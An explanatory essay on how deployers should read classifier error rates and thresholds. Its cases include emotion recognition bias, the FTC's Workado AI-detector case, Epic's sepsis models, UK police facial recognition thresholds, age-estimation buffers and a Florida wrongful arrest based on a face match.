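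The smile detector's developers were not the only ones to find an age gap. In *Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, Kim, Bryant and colleagues tested commercial emotion recognition from Amazon, Microsoft, Face++ and Sighthound in 2019 and 2020, using photos of 171 adults posing six expressions, such as anger, happiness and a neutral face. All four products did best on people aged 19 to 31 and worst on people aged 69 to 80, for whom none got above 68% mean accuracy. The photos weren't especially hard, since human judges had identified at least 95% of the expressions correctly. These results are too old to describe current products.

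In *Female, white, 27?*, Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022) examined two models that detect facial movements. For the lip movement that makes a smile, one model's F1 score was 0.76 for people aged 25 to 34 and 0.34 for those aged 45 to 54. The obvious explanation is a lack of older people in the training data, since about 89% of the frames used to train that model on facial movements showed people aged 15 to 34.

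Children don't fit this explanation. They appeared in under 4% of the training frames, yet the model's overall score was highest for them. Pahl and colleagues think this is because nearly all the test images of children came from a collection with sharp pictures and careful labels. Many of the older faces, by contrast, probably came from low-quality videos of patients with shoulder pain. The test of this model included only 24 people aged 45 or over, so the size of the age gap is uncertain. Someone who looked only at the training data would have been right to worry about older people but would also have worried needlessly about children.

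The researchers also found a failure that would have been very hard to predict in detail. Before the model can analyse a face, another program has to find it. In one collection with a dark blue background and soft lighting, that program found the face in only 20% of the frames of African-American women and 7% of those of African-American men, compared with more than 98% for everyone else. In a collection with a brighter background, it found 86% of African-American faces. A developer who knew the earlier research on skin colour could have expected some gap, but probably not one that depended so much on the background. Pahl and colleagues suspect that low contrast caused the failure, although increasing the contrast didn't help enough.

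### An academic text detector sold to marketers

A mismatch of population can involve texts as well as people. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* describes 12 classifiers that Sivesind and Winje built for a bachelor's thesis in Norway to tell human writing from AI writing. They trained one, the RoBERTa-academic-detector, on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. It correctly classified 98.2% of the abstracts in their test.

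Workado, which sells tools for writing marketing material, used this model in its "AI Content Detector" and advertised 98.3% accuracy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive advertising, objected. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company claimed that the detector was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia, and that it could recognise text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4 as well as ChatGPT. Workado had neither trained the model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted.

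The students had tested the model on non-academic text and posted the results online. Its best accuracy on that text was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. They had also published a free alternative trained on both abstracts and Wikipedia introductions, which did very well on a mixture of the two. Nobody had shown that the alternative worked on marketing copy either, but it would have been a more sensible starting point.

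This failure was easy to foresee. The card the students published for the project has no intended-use section, but the model's name includes the word "academic" and the card describes the training data. Anyone who read that much could have guessed that the model would do worse on advertisements.

It was harder to foresee which kind of error would increase. The FTC's complaint compares the detector to a coin toss, and its press release calls 53% the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content. Both descriptions understate the model's accuracy, because a coin toss would also mislabel half of all human texts as AI. If the students' two figures come from the same test of 1,000 texts, half of them by AI, the model caught 266 of the 500 AI texts. To be right 745 times in all, it must have recognised 479 of the 500 human texts, which means it mislabelled only about 4% of them.

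If so, the detector was more likely to harm a marketer checking whether AI-written copy sounded human than to get a student wrongly accused of cheating, which is the complaint's example. The detector would often pass text that readers or other detectors might recognise as AI. The complaint doesn't include a count of the people who suffered either harm.

Workado agreed to a settlement, and FTC commissioners later voted 3–0 to approve a final order. The order bars the company from making claims about such detectors without reliable evidence and requires it to notify eligible customers. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes the model as incapable of 98% accuracy "for its intended purpose". The agency means the purpose Workado advertised to customers, which the students had never claimed the model suited.

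### When the true cases are rare

A classifier can also become much less useful even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a passport office wants to reject photos of people who are smiling. It receives 10,000 photos, 100 of which show a smile, and runs them through a detector with false positive and false negative rates of 10% each.

1. The detector flags 90 of the 100 smiling photos and misses ten.
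2. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 other photos, which is 990.
3. It flags 1,080 photos in total, and 990 of them, or 92%, are wrong.

In a collection where half the people smile, only 10% of the same detector's "smiling" answers would be wrong. The passport office gets so many more wrong answers because there are 99 people without a smile for every person with one. If *b* is the base rate, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, then:

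False discovery rate = FPR × (1 − *b*) / [FPR × (1 − *b*) + (1 − FNR) × *b*]

The table shows the result for 10,000 photos at four base rates.

| Photos with a smile | Photos flagged | Wrongly flagged | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 1,800 | 900 | 50% |
| 100 (1%) | 1,080 | 990 | 92% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 1,008 | 999 | 99% |

The detector's overall accuracy is 90% in every row, so a deployer who looked only at accuracy would get no warning. At a base rate of 1%, the office could reach 99% accuracy by switching the detector off and accepting every photo.

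Hospitals have the same problem with sepsis alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested one such alert at four US health systems, setting the threshold at each so that it caught 60% of cases. At MetroHealth in Cleveland the false positive rate was 4%, but 80% of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis, because fewer than 2% of all the patients in the test there did. At Oregon Health & Science University the false positive rate was three times as high, but a smaller share of the flags, 74%, were wrong, because more than 6% of the patients had sepsis. A hospital that compared only false positive rates would wrongly expect MetroHealth's alerts to be correct more often.

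Anyone who knows the error rates and the base rate can foresee this problem with a little arithmetic. The developer knows the error rates and the deployer usually has a better idea of the base rate, so the developer should publish the false positive and false negative rates and let the deployer do the calculation. The false discovery rate on the smile detector's card is much harder to apply elsewhere, because it holds only for collections where about half the people smile.

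The calculation holds only if the error rates stay the same in the new setting, and they may not. Passport photos are well lit and taken from the front, so the detector might raise fewer false alarms on them than on photos of celebrities at parties. The office could test this on a few hundred old photos before relying on the detector. It could also raise the threshold, but the detector would then miss more smiles.

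The arithmetic predicts a false discovery rate of 92%, but the harm depends on what the office does with the flagged photos. If a clerk glances at each one before anyone rejects it, the office avoids looking at the other 8,920 photos and misses only ten smiles. If the office automatically rejects every flagged photo, 990 people have to pay for new ones unnecessarily.

### Misuses that nobody listed

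The smile detector's list of unsuitable uses does not include use by the passport office, and it would be unfair to blame the developers for that. The model card template describes intended uses as those "envisioned during development". Developers can only warn against misuses they think of, and a developer building a photo app has little reason to think about passports.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest a way to find some of the others. A developer whose classifier is for a particular workplace could test it twice, once on people like those who work there and once on people it might classify less accurately, such as children and the elderly. This would reveal many mismatches of population, but not the problem with treating smiles as happiness, because the labels on the extra photos would still record only appearance.

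Facts about how the developer made the classifier may be more useful than a longer list of out-of-scope uses. If a card states that annotators labelled appearance, that the photos are of celebrities and that about half of them show a smile, a deployer can foresee problems with using the classifier to grade moods, on pensioners or on passport photos, even if the developer thought of none of these uses. The deployer has to do more reasoning than a simple prohibition would require. Such facts also won't stop a company that doesn't look at them or doesn't care, as Workado had them available and made its claims anyway.

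### Harm within the intended use

A use can match the developer's stated purpose and still go badly. Epic Systems, a large supplier of health record software, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis in hospital patients, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it for that purpose. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters.

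Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on more than 38,000 stays at their own hospital from 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021. They measured its AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5. The model scored 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. (Some news stories, including one by MedCity News (2021), reported the 0.63 as the share of patients the model classified correctly, which is a different measure.)

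Patient Safety Solutions reports that, at the alert threshold the researchers used, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and had a false positive rate of 17%. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis, so in 10,000 stays the model would flag about 230 of the 700 patients with sepsis and about 1,580 of the others. Roughly 87% of its flags would be wrong. Andrew Wong, the study's first author, told MedCity News that the model "only had minimal benefit above usual clinical practice". The test measured missed cases and false alarms but didn't show that any patient died because of them.

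Part of the gap arose because the two sides defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but thought its definition, based on billing codes, was "imprecise" and not the one that matters to patients. A billing code records what a hospital charged for, which may differ from what happened in the patient's body and when. Treating the two as equivalent is the same mistake as taking a smile for a feeling, but here Epic had built the mistake into the intended use. A statement that read "predicts billing codes for sepsis" instead of "predicts sepsis" might have led a careful hospital to ask questions.

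The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics once they already suspect an infection, so some high scores would have given them no new information. The model's results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, or from slightly worse than guessing to quite good. In hindsight, most of the trouble came from mismatches of target and population that a label such as "for hospital patients" would not have revealed.

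Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), it learns from a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital trains it on its own patients, whereas the first version applied the same fixed formula everywhere. These changes address the mismatches, and Wong and colleagues found that they helped. Across 227,091 encounters at the four health systems, the new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and the new version did better at every site. It also lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only the scores from before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis.

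A statement can describe some of the remaining problems. Epic advises against relying on a score from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, this left 30% of sepsis patients without a reliable score before the condition began. Hospitals can plan for this limit if they know about it. But they can't get the right alert threshold from a document, because the score at which the model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across the four systems. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients.

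By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

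## Which error to minimise, and who should decide

A hospital that wanted its sepsis alert to catch 80% of cases, instead of the 60% in Wong and colleagues' test, could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. A test measures how many mistakes of each kind a threshold produces, but it can't show which threshold is best, because that depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

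### Finding the cheapest threshold

Suppose a smile detector's score is a true probability, so that 30% of the photos scoring 0.3 show a smile. Let *p* be a photo's score, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and assume correct answers cost nothing.

1. If the detector answers yes, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so a yes costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average.
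2. If it answers no, it is wrong with probability *p*, so a no costs *p* × C_FN on average.
3. Yes is the cheaper answer when (1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN.
4. Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN).
5. The detector should therefore answer yes when *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The deployer only has to decide how many times worse one mistake is than the other, because the threshold depends on that ratio alone. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

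Someone who wants the smiling photos from a party will probably mind misses more than false alarms. Nobody will look through the rejected photos again, so a missed smile is lost, while a false alarm takes a second to delete. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2.

For a passport office that automatically rejects smiling photos, false alarms are worse than misses. A false alarm makes somebody pay for a new photo and wait for their passport, while a missed smile does little harm. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold for rejecting a photo is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9.

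The table shows what happens to 100 photos that all score 0.3, of which 30 show a smile.

| Use | Cost of answering yes to all 100 | Cost of answering no to all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Party photos | 70 false alarms × 1 = 70 | 30 misses × 4 = 120 |
| Passport photos | 70 false alarms × 9 = 630 | 30 misses × 1 = 30 |

Both rows use the same detector and scores, but the party host should keep these photos as smiling and the passport office should accept them as not smiling. A threshold of 0.5 would give the passport office the right answer but cost the host 120 instead of 70.

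The smile detector's card reports every error rate at a threshold of 0.5, so neither of them could learn from it how the detector performs at the threshold they need. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that digital model cards include a slider to show results at different thresholds, and that developers explain the threshold they chose. The closest their own card comes to an explanation is the statement that all four error rates fall within the same range at 0.5. That makes the results look balanced, but it doesn't reflect how much harm either mistake does.

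Even with perfect scores, the rule counts the hundredth false alarm as no worse than the first. But a nurse who has answered 99 false sepsis alerts may ignore the next one, which could be real.

### When the score isn't a probability

Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 that isn't a true probability. Suppose the detector is overconfident, and only 70 of every 100 photos that score 0.92 show a smile. The passport office follows the rule and rejects all 100. The 30 wrong rejections cost 270, whereas accepting all 100 would have cost 70.

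A score can also be an accurate probability on the developer's test data but not on the deployer's, for instance because smiles are much rarer in passport photos than in the test photos.

The deployer can often work around this. If photos with higher scores are still more likely to show a smile, the deployer can run the detector on a few hundred of its own photos, label them by hand, add up the mistakes at each threshold, weighted by how serious they are, and pick the threshold with the lowest total, whether that is 0.6 or 0.97.

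This doesn't fully solve the problem if the scores are accurate for one group of people and too high for another. The threshold that best balances false alarms against missed cases in the first group will then cause too many false alarms in the second.

### Finding smiles, and missing men's

Mitchell and colleagues think the smile detector may be most useful where detecting a smile matters more than detecting the absence of one, as in an app that finds "fun moments" in a photo collection. This advice about which error matters more is in the body of the paper, not on the card.

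The detector wrongly labels some older men as smiling, which fits the advice because an unsmiling grandfather in an album of fun moments does no harm. But it also misses more of men's smiles than women's, and a miss is the worse mistake if the app's whole purpose is to find smiles.

Suppose the detector missed 5% of women's smiles and 12% of men's, which would fit the range on its card. From 200 smiling photos of each, the app would lose 10 of the women's and 24 of the men's. For a party album this is a small unfairness. A lower threshold would recover some of the men's missing photos but cause more false alarms. The card has no results at lower thresholds, so it isn't clear how many photos would be recovered.

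The app could also use a lower threshold for men than for women, chosen so that it missed the same share of cases in each group, but it would have to guess everyone's sex from their photo. Mitchell and colleagues note that equal false negative rates across groups meet a definition of fairness called equality of opportunity. A stricter definition, equality of odds, requires equal false positive rates as well. If the scores were true probabilities for both sexes, a threshold of 0.2 would already minimise the total harm from errors for each, so equalising the miss rates would increase it. Someone might reasonably accept that, since the rule behind the 0.2 threshold ignores how the harm is divided between men and women.

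The advice is also hard to reconcile with one of the card's intended uses, describing photos to blind people. A blind woman who wants to know whether her brother is smiling needs a "no" to be as reliable as a "yes". She is more likely to get a wrong "no" about her brother than about her sister.

### When one person chooses and another pays

The party host is affected by both kinds of mistake, so it makes sense to let the host choose. Mitchell and colleagues use surveillance to illustrate the harder case. The people watching may want few false negatives so that they don't miss anyone, while the people being watched may want few false positives so that they aren't wrongly picked out. The paper recommends that developers report all the error rates and explain which they prioritised and why. The smile detector's card reports all four error rates but doesn't name a priority.

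A shop camera might score how likely a customer is to be stealing. The manager thinks that missing a thief is four times as bad as stopping an innocent customer, so wants a threshold of 0.2. The customers think that being stopped is nine times as bad as the shop losing some goods, so would choose 0.9. They can't use the formula to settle this, because they disagree about the numbers that go into it.

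It can still make the disagreement easier to see. If the scores are true probabilities, a threshold of *t* is the best choice only for someone who thinks a false alarm is *t* / (1 − *t*) times as bad as a miss. A manager who sets 0.2 treats the humiliation of an innocent customer as a quarter as bad as a successful theft, and customers can ask whether that is right. Some may partly agree with the manager, since theft also raises the prices they pay.

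### British police and the face database

British police had a dispute of this kind in 2024. They compare faces from CCTV, phones and doorbell cameras with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The software scores how similar each photo is to the face and lists those above a threshold as possible matches.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the next month.

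The best public evidence of how a threshold affects this software is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which reports a test that the Home Office commissioned. The laboratory searched a database of about 180,000 custody photos using photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets. In 3,513 searches, the database also held another photo of the volunteer, which the software should have found. In another 3,914 searches, it held no photo of the volunteer, so anyone the software listed was a false match.

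| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, White | False matches, Asian | False matches, Black | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

These scores measure likeness and aren't probabilities, so the cost formula doesn't apply to them directly. But the table allows a similar calculation. Imagine 1,000 searches where the person is in the database and 1,000 where they aren't:

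- Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds 16 more of the right people and produces 25 more searches with a false match.
- Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 finds five more of the right people and produces 104 more searches with a false match.
- Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 finds three more and produces 195 more with a false match.

The last step is worth taking only if missing the right person is about 65 times as bad as listing a wrong one, which may be true for a murder inquiry but is much harder to believe for shoplifting.

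Police photos are often worse than the laboratory's, which were mostly sharp and well posed. True matches will tend to score lower on a blurred CCTV still, so a strict threshold loses more of them. This is the forces' best argument, and the laboratory itself notes that photo quality may call for a different threshold. On the laboratory's own photos, a threshold of 0.90 lost only about 8% of true matches. If police photos were as good, most of the leads the forces lost at that threshold would have pointed to the wrong person. Nobody seems to have published how many of the lost leads were correct, which would show whether the forces' complaint was fair.

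The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that, at the police's setting, the chance of finding a person who is in the database is over 99%. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false matches are much more common for Asian and Black people than for White people.

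Wilding and Boffey also report that, at certain settings, false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. The figure comes from a threshold of 0.80, where the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%. At 0.70 the rates were 71.6% and 14.9%, so the ratio falls to about five, even though Black women are falsely matched far more often than at 0.80. The ratio at 0.80 is also imprecise because it depends on very few false matches for white women. Anyone comparing thresholds should look at the rates, since a police force that reported only the ratio could make the lower threshold look fairer.

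At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the miss rates became unequal. The software found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the White volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. A missed match may benefit a suspect, but police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, whose families would want the match.

### Who ends up on the list

A false match affects someone in the database, who may become a suspect because they look like the unknown person in the CCTV still. The laboratory found that people on the list usually belonged to the same demographic group as the person in the search photo.

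It also calculated how the false top matches would be divided among groups if searches had the same mix of people as arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of the false top matches but only about 7% of the arrests the laboratory used. Black women would make up 9%, against 1% of arrests. White men would make up 29%, against 69% of arrests. The test database held roughly equal numbers from each group, so the real figures will differ.

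The Home Office replies that software never makes the decision. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigator reviews the match, and both need other evidence before anyone acts. If this always worked, a false match would waste only a few minutes of police time, and a low threshold would be reasonable. But in November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). When investigators make that mistake, a false match does much more harm than the Home Office's argument assumes.

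The number of searches makes this more serious. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a vendor's summary of the inspectorate's findings, reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. Somebody therefore had to check the results of about 216,000 searches. It isn't clear whether the inspectorate counted matches in the same way as the police documents that give the 56% and 14% figures.

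### A buffer of years in age checks

Shops and websites that can't sell to people under 18 face a similar choice of threshold when they use software that estimates a customer's age from a photo. The estimate is often a few years out, so a shop that accepted everyone estimated to be 18 or over would sell to many 17-year-olds. Deployers therefore add a buffer. Under a common policy called Challenge 25, customers pass without further checks if their estimated age is at least 25. Everyone else goes to a second check, which Regula, a vendor of identity checks, says involves reading a document or having a person review the case.

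The table gives an invented example in which the software's estimates are right on average and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.5 years.

| Challenge age | 17-year-olds who pass without a second check | 30-year-olds who need one |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 39% | Under 0.1% |
| 22 | 8% | 1% |
| 25 | 1% | 8% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 28% |
| 31 | Under 0.01% | 61% |

Real software is now about this good at Challenge 25. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) tests age-estimation algorithms and defines a false positive as an underage person whose estimated age is at or above the challenge age. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest false positive rate in NIST's results of 15 May 2026 was 0.017 (plus or minus 0.010), or about 17 in every 1,000, for an algorithm from the German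 company Dermalog.

Those people are 17-year-olds. ROC (2024), another vendor, explains that NIST's figure for Challenge 25 is an average over 12 groups, one for each sex in each of six regions of birth. A shop whose customers mostly come from one group may therefore see a higher or lower rate.

The algorithms have improved quickly. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST* reports that the best rate in NIST's first round, in 2024, was 0.047 on photos from immigration applications and 0.130 on photos from border crossings. The comparison with the 2026 rate of 0.017 is rough because the newer article doesn't specify which photos that rate came from.

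The buffer protects children by inconveniencing adults. Even a perfect estimator would send every customer aged 18 to 24 to the second check. That check takes most of them a few seconds, but someone without a passport or driving licence may in effect be refused. The burden can also differ between women and men. Biometric Update reports that an Onfido algorithm had false negative rates of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men, which were among the best results so far. It does not state the challenge age.

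Even so, this is a better arrangement than the police's. The second check in a shop relies on an ID, which doesn't depend on how old the customer looks. The police operator compares the same two faces that the software has already found alike, and so may well make the same mistake. The customer also knows about the check and can respond at once by showing ID, whereas a person whose custody photo appears in a list of possible matches usually won't know.

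### Fixed by the developer or left to the deployer

A developer can fix the threshold and release a classifier that outputs only yes or no. Every deployer then gets a tested threshold, and careless deployers can't replace it with a worse one. But the developer doesn't know whether the deployer is sorting party photos or rejecting passport applications, so it can't tell which mistake would do more harm.

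If the developer leaves the threshold open, the deployer can choose one that suits its own interests, but it might ignore the effects on others. A website loses customers each time it asks for an ID, so it has a reason to prefer a small buffer above the legal age unless the fine for selling to children is large. Regula reports that NIST recommends a challenge age above the legal one and tests 22, 25, 28 and 31. Testing several ages leaves the choice open but shows the deployer what each would do.

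A deployer can also move the threshold out of the range where a claim about the software holds. The National Physical Laboratory earlier tested NeoFace, face recognition software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. Computer Weekly reports that it found no significant differences between demographic groups at a threshold of 0.6. At 0.58 and below, according to ID Tech, Black people were significantly more likely to get false matches. A police force could thus quote the fairness result truthfully and lose it by turning the dial down by 0.02. (NeoFace's 0.6 isn't looser than the national database's 0.80, because the two programs score likeness differently.)

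Outsiders can check for this only if the police publish the threshold, as they do for some uses. Official figures in *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* list a threshold of 0.64 for cameras at Holyhead, along with the number of faces seen and incorrect alerts. The police could publish the same details for the national database. Knowing the threshold would help a suspect very little, since he can't choose how much he looks like his own custody photo.

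### Strictness set in words

Some classifiers released in 2026 let the deployer set the strictness in ordinary language. One is Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, which checks text and images for harmful content. According to its model card on FriendliAI's site, the deployer writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a comment promotes physical violence, and can add an instruction to be strict, moderate or lenient. The model answers yes or no. The deployer can also turn its confidence in "yes" into a score and set a threshold, which is 0.5 in the sample code.

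This is convenient for a forum that wants to tolerate swearing but not threats, since it can write that policy without training a new model. It also lets the deployer change how many comments are flagged through either the instruction or the threshold. A strict instruction with a threshold of 0.7 might flag more or fewer comments than a lenient one with a threshold of 0.3, and the card contains no results that show which. "Strict" is also much vaguer than 0.7. Two moderators could easily write it with different error rates in mind, and neither could tell from the card which rates they would get.

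The card's main results are F1 scores at a threshold of 0.5, which don't show the balance between missed harmful messages and false flags. Shieldstral has an F1 of about 84% on ToxicChat, a set of user messages. A classifier would get that score if it caught 99% of the harmful messages and 27% of its flags were wrong, or if it caught 73% and 1% of its flags were wrong. The first would suit a children's site with plenty of human moderators, and the second would suit a forum that deletes comments automatically.

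The comparison with Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a similar problem. Qwen3Guard can mark content as "controversial", which a strict deployer counts as unsafe and a loose one counts as safe. Mistral averaged the results of the two settings. This is a fair way to rank models in a table, but a deployer has to choose one setting or the other.

Deployers can get the missing numbers by testing their exact instruction on their own labelled comments and retesting whenever they reword it. A developer could make this easier by publishing false positive and false negative rates for one standard instruction at each level of strictness.

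### Who speaks for the people being classified

The police forces that wanted more leads told the chiefs' council and got the threshold lowered within a month. The people in the database had no similar way to object because they didn't know about the change. Bot Mutiny reports that inspectors found the database included custody photos the police should have deleted.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law and might have spoken for them, was unaware of the bias too. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it disclosed that it had learned of the bias only the week before. By then police chiefs had known for more than a year. The office called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

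After the story became public, Liberty (2025), a civil rights group, criticised the police for continuing to roll out a system they knew to be biased. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that digital rights groups later sent the Home Office a joint list of minimum protections. These groups know the subject well, but the people in the database did not choose them as their representatives, and they may give less weight to missed matches than a victim of crime would. Most people could become either a victim who wants the police to find an attacker or a stranger who looks like the attacker.

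The government has tried asking the public more directly. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) draws on a survey of 3,920 adults and on meetings with under-represented groups. But asking whether police face recognition is acceptable doesn't settle where to set the threshold. It would be more useful to ask whether people would accept 104 more searches with a false match in order to find five more of the right people. People can understand that trade-off without knowing how the software works, and they could answer differently for murder and shoplifting.

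The Home Office plans a new law and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. One standard could cap the false match rate for the worst-affected group at, say, 2%. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.80 would exceed that cap but 0.85 would meet it. At 0.85, the police would still find 97% of the people who were in the database. They would probably find fewer from blurred CCTV stills, and the laboratory could measure how many by repeating its test on such photos.

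## Whether users keep to the stated limits

Even at a well-chosen threshold, a face recognition search will list some innocent people, so a lot depends on how the police use the list. A vendor or police force can tell officers not to rely on it, but this protects nobody if officers ignore the instruction.

Police face recognition and university AI-text detectors are good cases for checking whether users keep to a stated limit. The limit is widely published, easy to understand and almost the same in both fields. Police shouldn't arrest someone on a match alone, and universities shouldn't punish a student on a score alone.

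### Why a match is only a lead

American police run the same kind of search as British police. The software returns a ranked list of the most similar photos, whether or not the culprit's photo is in the database. The table shows an invented search with that photo in the database, and the same search without it.

| Rank | Culprit in the database | Culprit not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Culprit, 0.94 | Stranger A, 0.93 |
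| 2 | Stranger A, 0.93 | Stranger B, 0.91 |
| 3 | Stranger B, 0.91 | Stranger C, 0.90 |

The officer sees the names and scores but not the column headings, so she can't tell which of the two lists she has. A minimum score would remove weak candidates, but stranger A would pass almost any threshold that the culprit passes.

Every candidate in the second column is wrong. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from its lawsuit on behalf of a wrongly arrested Florida man, calls this a false positive rate of 100%. The usual term is false discovery rate.

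Large databases are more likely to contain lookalikes. FACES, a database that police across Florida share, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including driving licence photos. If one stranger's photo in a million looked enough like the culprit to mislead an officer, FACES would contain about 38 such photos.

A likeness score of 93% doesn't mean there is a 93% chance that the photos show the same person, so the score doesn't solve this problem. A former Detroit police chief estimated that the software would misidentify people 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in an earlier case. This rough estimate is believable if many searches use poor CCTV stills or look for people who aren't in the database.

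In 2022, the police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, adopted an order under which FACES results are "strictly investigative leads" and officers must base any action on the department's own identification. The sheriff's office that runs FACES teaches its users that they need to investigate independently. Amazon gives police similar advice, and Clearview AI, which sells searches of photos collected from the internet, describes its results as leads that officers have to verify.

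### The Jacksonville Beach case

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Almost ten months later, a deputy arrested Robert Dillon for it at his home in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. The details of the investigation come mainly from the ACLU's complaint, which gives one side's account.

The restaurant had CCTV, but an officer apparently photographed the screen with his phone instead of copying the video. In the photos, the suspect's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lead investigator sent pictures of the suspect to nearby forces. On 15 December, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that a face recognition program had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The ACLU believes the sergeant didn't mention that this was only a lead, or how many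 other people were on the list.

The investigator phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. In January another officer showed six photos to the restaurant's manager, who had been working on the night of the incident. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure.

The photo lineup adds much less evidence to the software match than it seems to. The software chose Dillon because he resembled the man on the CCTV, while police choose the other photos in such a lineup because they resemble the suspect. Dillon's face was therefore likely to be the closest of the six to the one the manager remembered, whether or not he was guilty.

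Better evidence was available, and some of it was already in the file.

| Evidence | What the police did with it, according to the ACLU |
|---|---|
| Number plate cameras | Searched for Dillon's two vehicles, found neither in the county that week, and left this out of the warrant request |
| The manager's remark that the man was a regular | Left out of the request, along with how far away Dillon lived |
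| Dillon's denial and his scar | Left out of the request, and never compared the scar with the video |
| Records of the man's food order | Never asked McDonald's for them |
| CCTV from the man's earlier visits | Never looked at it |
| The girl's own memory | Never showed her any photos |

(The number plate search covered three days, from the day before the incident to the day after.)

The file has no entries between 19 January and 31 July 2024, when the investigator asked for a warrant. A judge signed it the next day. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), on 26 August the deputy arrested Dillon, who spent the night in jail and put up the title to his truck to get out on bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest.

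A sergeant who worked for Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, had supplied the match. Waters said he would probably kick out an officer who brought him a face recognition hit as probable cause, "because that's not how it works". The Jacksonville Beach police said only that prosecutors decide whether a warrant request goes ahead.

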